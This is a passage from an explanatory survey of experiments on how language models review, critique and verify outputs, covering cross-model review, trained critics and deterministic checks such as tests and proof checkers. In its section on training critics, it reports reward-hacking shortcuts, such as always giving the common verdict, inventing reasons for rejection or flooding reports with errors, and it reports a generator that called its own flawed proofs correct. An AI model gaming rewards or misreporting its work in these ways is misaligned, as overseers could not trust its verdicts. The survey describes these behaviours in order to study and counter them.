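| Tutorials | 24.5 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 15.4 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

On tutorials, every outside reviewer beat every form of same-model review. On code, fresh Claude beat every outside reviewer, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Its precision was 46.9%, against 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request, although GPT-5.4 found slightly more errors. Song suggests that the generator understands its own programming patterns better, while documents benefit from another model's expectations. Each category has only ten pieces, and Song did not test the reversal for significance, so the result is a reason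 to try both reviewers on one's own work but does not establish a general rule.

In a smaller test on 12 fact-checked news articles, GPT-5.4 again had the highest F1 (24.4%, against 20.7% for fresh Claude). Over three runs, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the 43 known errors and Claude found 55.8%. Precision was below 16% for every reviewer, so people would have had to check roughly six reported errors to find each real one.

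**Unfamiliar tools.** In the main experiment, 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, a type of error the generator would rarely make. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer trained on older data can easily mistake a new tool for an invented one, and a reviser that trusts it would remove something that works. Song identified these cases by keywords and did not check them by hand.

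Other weaknesses of the study affect the comparison between models. GPT-5.4 ran inside Codex, which can read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer key, although none of its reports mentions it. The reviewers also ran under different system instructions, and the Claude reviews are the ones from the earlier experiment that are hard to verify.

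The scoring program may have favored some models' writing styles. It could credit a report just for naming the right line, and nobody audited its matches or independently checked the answer key. The main scores exclude 14 failed calls, nine by Gemini 2.5 Flash and five by GPT-5.4. Song recorded token counts only for the Gemini reviews, so the cost per error is unknown. The results cover only models in use in early 2026.

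### Separating ability from difference

The most serious limitation is that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote everything. When GPT-5.4 finds more errors in Claude's work than Claude does, the reason may be that GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer in general or that it is a different model from the writer. An experiment with only one model writing can't separate these explanations, however many pieces it includes.

A crossed design can separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of its being a different model from the generator. Models A and B both generate, and each reviews its own work and the other's. If only ability matters, the same model will be the better reviewer of both sets. If only difference matters, the better reviewer of each set will be the model that didn't generate it.

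Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used this design with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models wrote programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It returned a final program, so it was also the reviser. Hidden tests checked whether each program was correct before and after review.

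| Generator | Reviewer | Right before | Repaired | Broken | Right after | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 | 79% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 | 64% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 | 30% | 12% |

Claude was the better reviewer of both sets, as one would expect if ability explained the results. The two cross-model pairings together gained 11 correct programs (21 minus 10), while the two self-reviews gained 15. Each total includes each model once as generator and once as reviewer. If the effects of generator and reviewer are additive, they cancel out when the two totals are compared, and these figures give no evidence of an advantage from using a different model.

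That addition is only an approximation, since Claude's drafts left just ten errors to repair. Xiang and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of the direction of review from that of the gap in ability. The experiment also covers only one pair of models on one benchmark. Still, it shows that adding a second company's model is not always safe, because GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 82.8%, a statistically significant loss.

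In one example of a loss, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working program, which kept a sorted list, with one that used a different data structure and failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues believe that harmful reviews tend to rewrite whole solutions while helpful ones tend to fix a single fault, but they did not count how often each happened. The prompt may have encouraged rewriting because it always required a final program and never a separate decision on whether to change anything.

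Some of the repairs may have had little to do with finding bugs. Claude repaired 26 programs for GPT-5.5, and in one of them it only removed formatting marks that had kept the test program from reading the code. A pipeline free to use either model would have done better with Claude alone and no review. Claude alone solved 106 problems at about $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer solved 104 at about $0.44 each.

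The reviewers all did worse in a much larger crossed experiment. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten coding models work through long series of requests in 140 open-source projects. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, including its own. Reviewers did not know which model had written the code, and they could write and run tests.

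As reviewers, the four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, 53% of the verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing. No reviewer's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code.

If 80 of 100 implementations are correct, a strict reviewer at that limit who rejects 65% of wrong code and 50% of correct code would reject 13 wrong implementations and 40 correct ones. Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one mostly exchanges missed errors for false alarms. The strictness of the OpenAI models is also consistent with the damage GPT-5.5 did to Claude's working programs.

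These errors were probably harder to find than most, because the agents usually submitted work once it had passed their own tests, so the obvious mistakes were already gone. Code counted as wrong if it failed hidden tests that the original developers had written, but the agents worked from descriptions written by language models. Three models checked each description against the tests, but no person did, so some "wrong" code may have failed on a detail that the description left unclear. Contest problems state their requirements more completely, which may be one reason the reviewers in the LiveCodeBench experiment repaired so many more programs.

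### Disagreement as an error signal

A second model can help detect errors without writing a review. When a language model reads a text, it calculates a probability for each token given the text before it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let a second model read the question and the generator's answer, then measure how improbable the answer is according to that model. For an answer of T tokens, with p₁ to p_T as their probabilities, their measure is

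cross-model perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T)/T).

If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If it gives both 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. A high perplexity suggests an error. The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't generate any text.

Applying the same formula to the generator's own probabilities gives a clean comparison, because only the model scoring the answer changes. The generator's probabilities can show where it was uncertain, but they miss the mistakes it made confidently. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the generator's own. On GSM8K the figures were 0.62 and 0.53. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the generator's uncertainty (0.78) did slightly better than the second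 model's perplexity (0.75), so a pipeline could do without the second model there.

Having the second model answer the question itself takes more compute but can work far better than perplexity. Among model pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points, checking whether the two answers matched gave an AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K, against 0.62 for perplexity. The two methods performed almost equally on MMLU, at 0.76 and 0.75. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct and using the probability of "Yes" gave only 0.52 on MMLU, close to chance. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and could not reason before giving that verdict.

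The experiment also offers some evidence that using a different model helps, apart from any advantage in ability. On MMLU, the signal was no better when the second model was much more accurate than the generator than when it was only slightly more accurate. Some of the best results came from models of similar size from different developers. When Qwen 2.5 7B read the answers of OLMo 3 7B, AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty did no better than chance. Despite their similar size, though, Qwen was the more able model, scoring 72% on the test to OLMo's 56%.

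On trivia questions, the signal improved as the second model's lead in accuracy grew. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B differed in accuracy by only one point, and Qwen's perplexity on Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Presumably the two models lacked much of the same knowledge. Perplexity can also penalise a correct answer for unusual wording. In every pair Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the generator, so the results don't show whether a weaker model's disagreement would be a useful warning.

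## Critics trained to find errors

The reviewers in the previous sections were general-purpose models given a review prompt. If a trained critic does better, the reason may be practice at finding errors, extra data about the kind of task under review, or extra compute when it runs. The fairest test compares the critic with the same model before training, using the same number of calls. Comparing it with newer general-purpose models also matters, because switching to one may be easier than training a critic.

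### Labels, rewards and shortcuts

Training a critic requires outputs with known errors. Developers can plant the errors themselves, so they know exactly where they are, but planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make. They can pay experts to label real outputs, which is slow and expensive. Where a program can check the work, they can use its results as labels. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, used the proof checker Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. With the same training budget, critics trained on these labels beat critics trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. The researchers can't yet say how much of the gain came from better labels and how much from training on proofs. Labels can also come from what happens after the work is finished. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) based its labels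 on whether developers merged an agent's code and how much of the code survived later changes.

Training often begins with fine-tuning, in which the critic learns to imitate example critiques. The researchers behind *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) needed this step because their small critic produced malformed verdicts without it. Reinforcement learning follows. In a common version, the critic writes a group of critiques of the same output, and each receives a reward R. Training then makes each critique more or less likely according to

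advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If half of the critiques in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. If all earn the same reward, the critic learns nothing from the group. The choice of reward therefore determines what the critic learns, including any shortcuts.

| What earns the reward | Possible shortcut | Countermeasure |
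|---|---|---|
| A correct verdict | Give the more common verdict every time | Train on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs |
| A correct verdict | Reject a wrong output for an invented reason | Check the complaints separately |
| Finding or locating the labelled errors | Report a great many errors | Penalise false alarms and repetition |
| A successful repair | Solve the task and pass on the answer | Penalise critiques that reveal the answer |
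| A successful repair | Write something vague and rely on the reviser | Check that the critique is relevant |

Some of these shortcuts have appeared in practice. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward for covering the points in human critiques led a model to write far too many critiques. A reward based on F1 worked better at first, but with longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) checked whether its model had collapsed to giving every step the same verdict and found that it hadn't. The model flagged 23% of reasoning steps, close to the estimated error rate of 19%, although similar rates don't show that it flagged the right steps.

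Rewarding repairs is harder to do well, because a reviser may succeed without help from the critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring the critique to identify a real weakness, the reviser to act on it, and the text to improve in that respect. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions for another model and, to discourage leaked answers, penalizes rewrites that make the correct answer much easier to predict.

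### OpenAI's critic for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that comments on code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted it to help the contractors whose ratings are used to train ChatGPT, so the experiments had no step for revising the code.

To train CriticGPT, researchers had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and trained CriticGPT to score well on it. The planted bugs gave contractors something definite to judge the critiques by. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably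 because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made, and in over 80% on code with planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. However, a person had already noticed each of ChatGPT's own bugs, so the 63% is weak evidence about bugs that people tend to miss.

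The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, but also to include false alarms and trivial complaints. CriticGPT made fewer such complaints than ChatGPT but many more than people did. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance with a search at the time of use. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + w × number of comments.

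A larger w produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. Without this search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, so some of its coverage came from extra computation at inference time.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, deleting some and occasionally adding others, wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. These pairings of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms.

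Training on critiques helped even without the search. CriticGPT alone had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a ChatGPT version with a similar amount of training. A rough extrapolation suggested that a model without this training would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to match it on planted bugs. General models have improved greatly since then, so a current one may well match CriticGPT without special training, but these experiments can't show that.

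CriticGPT also found problems outside code. It reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw its critique agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had criticised, so the two groups of answers differ.

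### Rewarding repairs that pass tests

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to critique solutions to programming problems written by an identical copy of the model, the generator. In the first stage, the model wrote critiques with the test results in its prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the critic to produce the same critiques without the results, so the finished critic works without tests. In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of a program, the generator revised the program in response to each, and a critique earned a reward of 1 if the revision passed all the tests.

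The table gives results for one review and one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems. Before review, 7.9% of the programs were correct. The repair and break rates are calculated from the published shares of all problems.

| Critic | Right after review | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |
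| Qwen2.5-Coder after fine-tuning | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after both stages | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |

The trained critic led to no more repairs than GPT-4o did, but it did better overall because its critiques broke fewer correct programs. Better verdicts do not guarantee better revisions. Fine-tuning alone raised the critic's average F1 from 61.2 to 68.6, close to the 69.1 reached with full training, but the revised programs were no better than with the untrained critic. *RefCritic* (2025), in which maths critics were rewarded for both correct verdicts and successful revisions, also reports that fine-tuning alone was not enough.

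Every critic in the table had the same number of calls, so extra inference doesn't explain the difference. Extra data might explain it, because the critic was trained on a filtered set of 18,820 contest problems and could have learned more about solving them. With five rounds of review, accuracy rose to 16.2%, about double the starting figure, and the break rate stayed at 11%.

Xie and colleagues then used the critic with GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one in training. On CodeContests, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.6% to 23.0%, fixing 6.3% of wrong solutions and breaking 12% of correct ones. The untrained Qwen critic lowered accuracy slightly, to 20.2%. But on LiveCodeBench the untrained critic did better, raising accuracy from 32.3% to 35.4%, while the trained one raised it to 33.4%. Averaged over three benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 43.5% without review, 44.1% with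 the untrained critic and 44.8% with the trained one. There is evidence that a weaker critic can guide a stronger generator, but it comes mostly from one benchmark.

The trained critic also tended to prompt larger rewrites than self-review did. On LiveCodeBench, with Qwen as the generator, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

### Advice while an agent is working

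A critic can also give advice before the output is finished. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic called Caddie to read an agent's work so far and suggest what to do next. They rewarded Caddie based on whether the agent eventually succeeded. In the tests, the agent could ask for advice up to three times.

The table shows success rates in percent on 200 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages. Caddie is a version of Qwen3 4B trained only on Qwen3 4B's own attempts.

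| Generator | No critic | Untrained Qwen3 4B | Untrained Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

Kimi K3, a newer model not trained as a critic, is far more capable than Caddie's trained 4B critic, but its success rate fell by eight points with its own advice and rose by 12 with Caddie's. The untrained 4B critic was available on the same terms, so the option of extra calls can't explain Caddie's lead either.

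Training on the task could explain much of the gain. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B itself to answer MuSiQue questions, it scored 49.7% without a critic, slightly above the 46.9% the untrained model scored with Caddie's help. Adding a critic trained for this improved generator raised the score to 63.6%, although it also required extra calls. The researchers warn that on short tasks without tools, a critic trained this way may learn to solve the task and tell the agent to copy its answer.

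The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. When agents had to search Wikipedia instead of using supplied passages, a critic trained for that setting added between 0.8 and 6.2 points for the three larger generators. On web research questions, the critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8 27B's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. On 40 simulated retail customer-service tasks, advice from untrained Kimi K3 raised Qwen's success rate from 50.3% to 59.7%, about as much as the trained critics did. But on 20 airline tasks, Kimi K3's advice lowered it from 74.4% to 62.5%, while the trained critics raised it to 75.6% and 78.1%. An untrained model can therefore match a trained critic on some unfamiliar tasks, but these test sets are too small to show when.

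### Checking the critic's complaints

No test suite can show that a proof in ordinary language is valid, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to judge such proofs. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The critic, which they call a verifier, had to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Apart from a formatting requirement, its reward was

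1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof 0 because of an error that doesn't exist still receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with a worthless explanation received no reward.

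The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that supplied these ratings also supplied the training reward. Some of the rise may therefore come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

The researchers also trained the generator against both verifiers. When they had asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it had tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. In the new training, it wrote a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and earned

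0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score.

The assessment score is the accuracy of the generator's predicted score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. A flawed proof earns 0 if the generator labels it correct and 0.24 if the generator accurately describes the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. This scoring rewards the generator for reporting errors, and rewards it more for fixing them.

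As the generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to label, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each proof several times and the meta-verifier check any problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training.

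In tests graded by experts, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results depended on heavy inference compute as well as training. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. The final generator had been trained to review its own work and wrote both the proofs and the analyses, with no separate critic.

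Newer general models still have trouble judging proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models not trained as critics on 888 expert-labelled, model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. The last column counts only rejections whose explanation adequately matched the experts' analysis. All figures are percentages.

| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with an adequate explanation |
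|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview 35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation. That matters little if the pipeline only blocks bad proofs, but a reviser needs to know what to fix. The comparison may be unfair to Intern-S2, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which its verdicts varied.

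They then trained Intern-S2 on about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs, with a reward for matching the experts' analysis as well as their verdict. Most of the labelled proofs contained errors, which could have taught the critic to reject too much, so the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. On a separate test set, the finished system scored 82.1 for its verdicts, well above GPT-5.5. (The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for valid proofs and the rejection rate for invalid ones.)

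This system reviews each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight reviews do. Suppose a single review accepts 95% of valid proofs and 60% of invalid ones. If the reviews were independent, all eight would accept 66% of the valid proofs and under 2% of the invalid ones. Repeated reviews by one model are correlated, so the real change would be smaller, but the rule alone can make a lenient critic strict. The score of 82.1 therefore reflects specialised training, new expert data and eight times the inference. The result shows that a trained system can still beat a strong general model on proofs, but not how much of its lead would remain if both reviewed each proof only once.

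### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train the generator to review and revise its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 maths problems. After the model answered each problem, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. The table gives the accuracy of the first and second answers in percent, with repair and break rates calculated from the published shares.

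| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, the two-stage method | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5% | 2.3% |

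The data for fine-tuning on successful corrections contained no examples of leaving a right answer alone, and the model still changed many right answers to wrong ones. When the other fine-tuning method's data also included pairs in which both the first and second answers were right, the model stopped making changes that affected correctness. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". Giving a good first answer and then revising it little or not at all fit the training data as well as real self-correction did.

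Fine-tuning also trained the model on errors that differed from the ones it later made. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. The same problem appeared with code. After fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right programs, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of another model's programs, up from 47.3%. On a separate benchmark, however, revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

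Reinforcement learning solves the mismatch because the model practises on its current answers. It did not prevent collapse by itself, however, so SCoRe uses two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for a correct second answer, with a penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model. It therefore has to improve through revision. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of

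α × (second-answer reward − first-answer reward),

where α is a positive constant. The bonus is positive for a repair, negative for a break and zero if correctness doesn't change. Without the first stage, the gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On the 500 problems, the untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones, while the SCoRe model corrected 29 and spoiled 7. The leading prompt partly caused the untrained model's losses, since that model lost only one point with the Self-Refine method.

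SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points more accurate than those of a model trained only to give good first answers, which scored 61.8%, but they required another call. Kumar and colleagues also compared two ways of using 32 responses per problem. Voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers that had each been revised once raised it by 10.5. The calls spent on revision were therefore worthwhile for this model, at least when compute is counted in responses and not tokens.

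A later method, *ReCrit* (2026), also bases its training on how the answer changes after feedback. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B's revised answers on three scientific benchmarks from 38.2% to 51.5%. Four other training methods reached only 39.1% to 41.7%, so additional training alone doesn't explain the gain.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen 2.5 models. They trained one version to solve maths problems and the other only to judge whether its own answers were correct, without revising them. They trained the second version on equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that it couldn't earn rewards by always giving the same verdict. The table shows how well each version judged another model's solutions and how well it solved problems itself, averaged over six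 benchmarks.

| Model | Correct verdicts: untrained, trained to solve, trained to judge | Problems solved: trained to solve, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.6%, 46.0%, 62.3% | 20.2%, 21.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.8%, 55.2%, 65.7% | 28.5%, 29.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5%, 68.8%, 69.5% | 38.9%, 38.4% |

Learning to judge thus improved problem-solving about as much as learning to solve did. Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve doesn't improve judging, but this holds only for the two smaller models. The 7B model's judging improved by 4.4 points from learning to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 from learning to judge. The advantage of specialised training may therefore shrink as models grow, and the study tested no model larger than 7B.

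The models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions. The 7B model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more selective checking, and the models trained to judge did recover more often from mistakes planted in unfinished solutions. But training to solve may also have made the other model's answers longer.

Learning to judge made self-review more useful for choosing among answers. Adding verdicts from the judge-trained 1.5B model to a majority vote raised its accuracy on a 500-problem maths test by 1.2 points, while adding verdicts from the version trained to solve lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. All three models solved problems better when training alternated between judging and solving than when they trained only to solve, with average gains of 0.9 to 2.5 points.

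## Tests, compilers, proof checkers and other deterministic checks

A model that reviews code, even one trained as a critic, estimates from the text whether the code works. A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, so it gives the same result each time it runs on the same output, and a convincing explanation can't change that result. But each kind of check covers only part of what makes an output correct.

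| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The code follows the grammar of its language | What the code does |
| Type checker | The code doesn't use, say, text where it needs a number | Whether the number is right |
| Test suite | The code gave the expected results on the chosen inputs | All other inputs |
| Constraint checker | The solution satisfies every constraint that someone wrote down | Whether the constraints match the request |
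| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof follows from the rules | Whether the proved statement is the intended one |

A compiler includes a parser and, in many languages, a type checker. The median function that returns only one of the two middle values would pass both, because it is valid code that returns a number. It would also pass any test suite that uses only lists with an odd number of entries.

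Some deterministic checks work on prose. One Self-Refine task requires a text to use 20 to 30 given words. A short program can find any missing word, though it can't judge whether the text makes sense.

A check gives the same result every time only if its environment stays the same. Tests can depend on the operating system, the installed libraries or a network connection. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that when it ran this 500-problem subset of SWE-bench, it left out 16 problems because they did not run reliably on its machines.

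### Soundness and completeness

A check is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. One task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a model's solution that converts the numbers to integers, so it wrongly leaves out 0.5, which becomes 0. The original tests are not sound, because they contain only integers and accept this solution. A larger test suite with decimals exposed the error.

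The original tests are therefore unsound, meaning that they let errors through. They would be incomplete if they raised false alarms, for instance by rejecting a correct function because its numbers weren't in ascending order when the task doesn't specify an order.

Tests can rarely be sound for a function that accepts unlimited inputs, because they try only some of those inputs. A proof checker is sound for the formal statement it checks. It may fail to accept a valid proof within its time limit, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that this mostly leads to extra attempts.

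### Running code and predicting its output

Contest problems usually include a few example tests in the question. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) found that programs by Qwen3 32B passed these examples only 56% of the time on CodeContests, although the model could read them while writing. Running the programs on the examples would have exposed the failures. A reviewer that only reads the code has to work out what it would do and may misunderstand it in the same way as the generator, whereas the result of running it doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the code.

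Maimon and colleagues tested how much a model can achieve by predicting test results instead of running the tests. The model writes a program, then predicts its output for each example test in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the expected output. In another prompt, it compares the predicted and expected outputs and either submits the program or rewrites it. It can write up to ten versions.

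The table shows the percentage of problems that CWM, an open-weight coding model, solved from CodeContests (282 problems) and LiveCodeBench (287 problems). The trained versions learned to solve contest problems, and one also learned to predict the output of programs.

| Version of CWM | Test results | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | none, one answer | 49.0 | 57.4 |
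| As released | predicted | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Trained to solve | none, one answer | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Trained to solve and predict | predicted | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Trained to solve and predict | real | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Without the special training, predicted results lowered scores. Qwen3 32B fell from 58.6% to 38.5% on LiveCodeBench, a larger drop than CWM's. Maimon and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model often predicted the wrong result and ignored the feedback. As released, CWM predicted program outputs correctly 57.7% of the time on CodeContests, compared with 80.2% for the version trained on both skills.

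After training, predicted results gave most of the benefit of real ones. The trained model's first answers on CodeContests were right 57.8% of the time. Revising them with predicted results added 5.4 points, compared with about 7.5 with real results. The revised answers were 2.4 points more accurate than those of the version trained only to solve problems, but they required extra calls.

Prediction may still be worthwhile where running the code is impractical, as with the machine-learning tasks Maimon and colleagues mention, which take up to nine hours to run. Their method has trouble with demanding calculations such as multiplying large numbers, and they tested it only on single-file programs.

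### The verdict and the feedback message

A check's verdict is pass or fail. Many checks also give a feedback message that describes the failure, such as the input that caused it and the result the program returned. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, separated the effects of the two. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

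- Game of 24 asks for a way to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring asks for a colour for each point in a network so that no two connected points match.
- Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscure names for the actions and objects.

A program can check any of these answers perfectly without a reference solution. For graph colouring, it only has to compare the colours at both ends of each connection.

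In one version of the experiment, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers in a separate query, so the review had a fresh context. In others, a program checked the answers instead and reported only the verdict, the first error or all the errors. In these versions, the generator saw all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and had up to 15 rounds. In the last version, the generator saw neither, and the pipeline repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

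| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as reviewer | Program, verdict only | Program, first error | Program, all errors | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | not tested | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

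GPT-4's reviews lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its reviews did help in ordinary Blocksworld, where it rejected only 15% of correct plans. Newer models check such problems far better. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repaired most of its wrong SAT answers without breaking any right ones. But a program can check a colouring without errors and with very little computation.

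The checking program ends the loop at the first right answer, as the answer key did in the 2023 self-correction experiments. The test is fair here because the program needs no answer key and would be available in real use. Without the program, extra attempts helped little. Choosing the most common of 15 answers solved 4% to 42% of the problems, about the same as a single answer.

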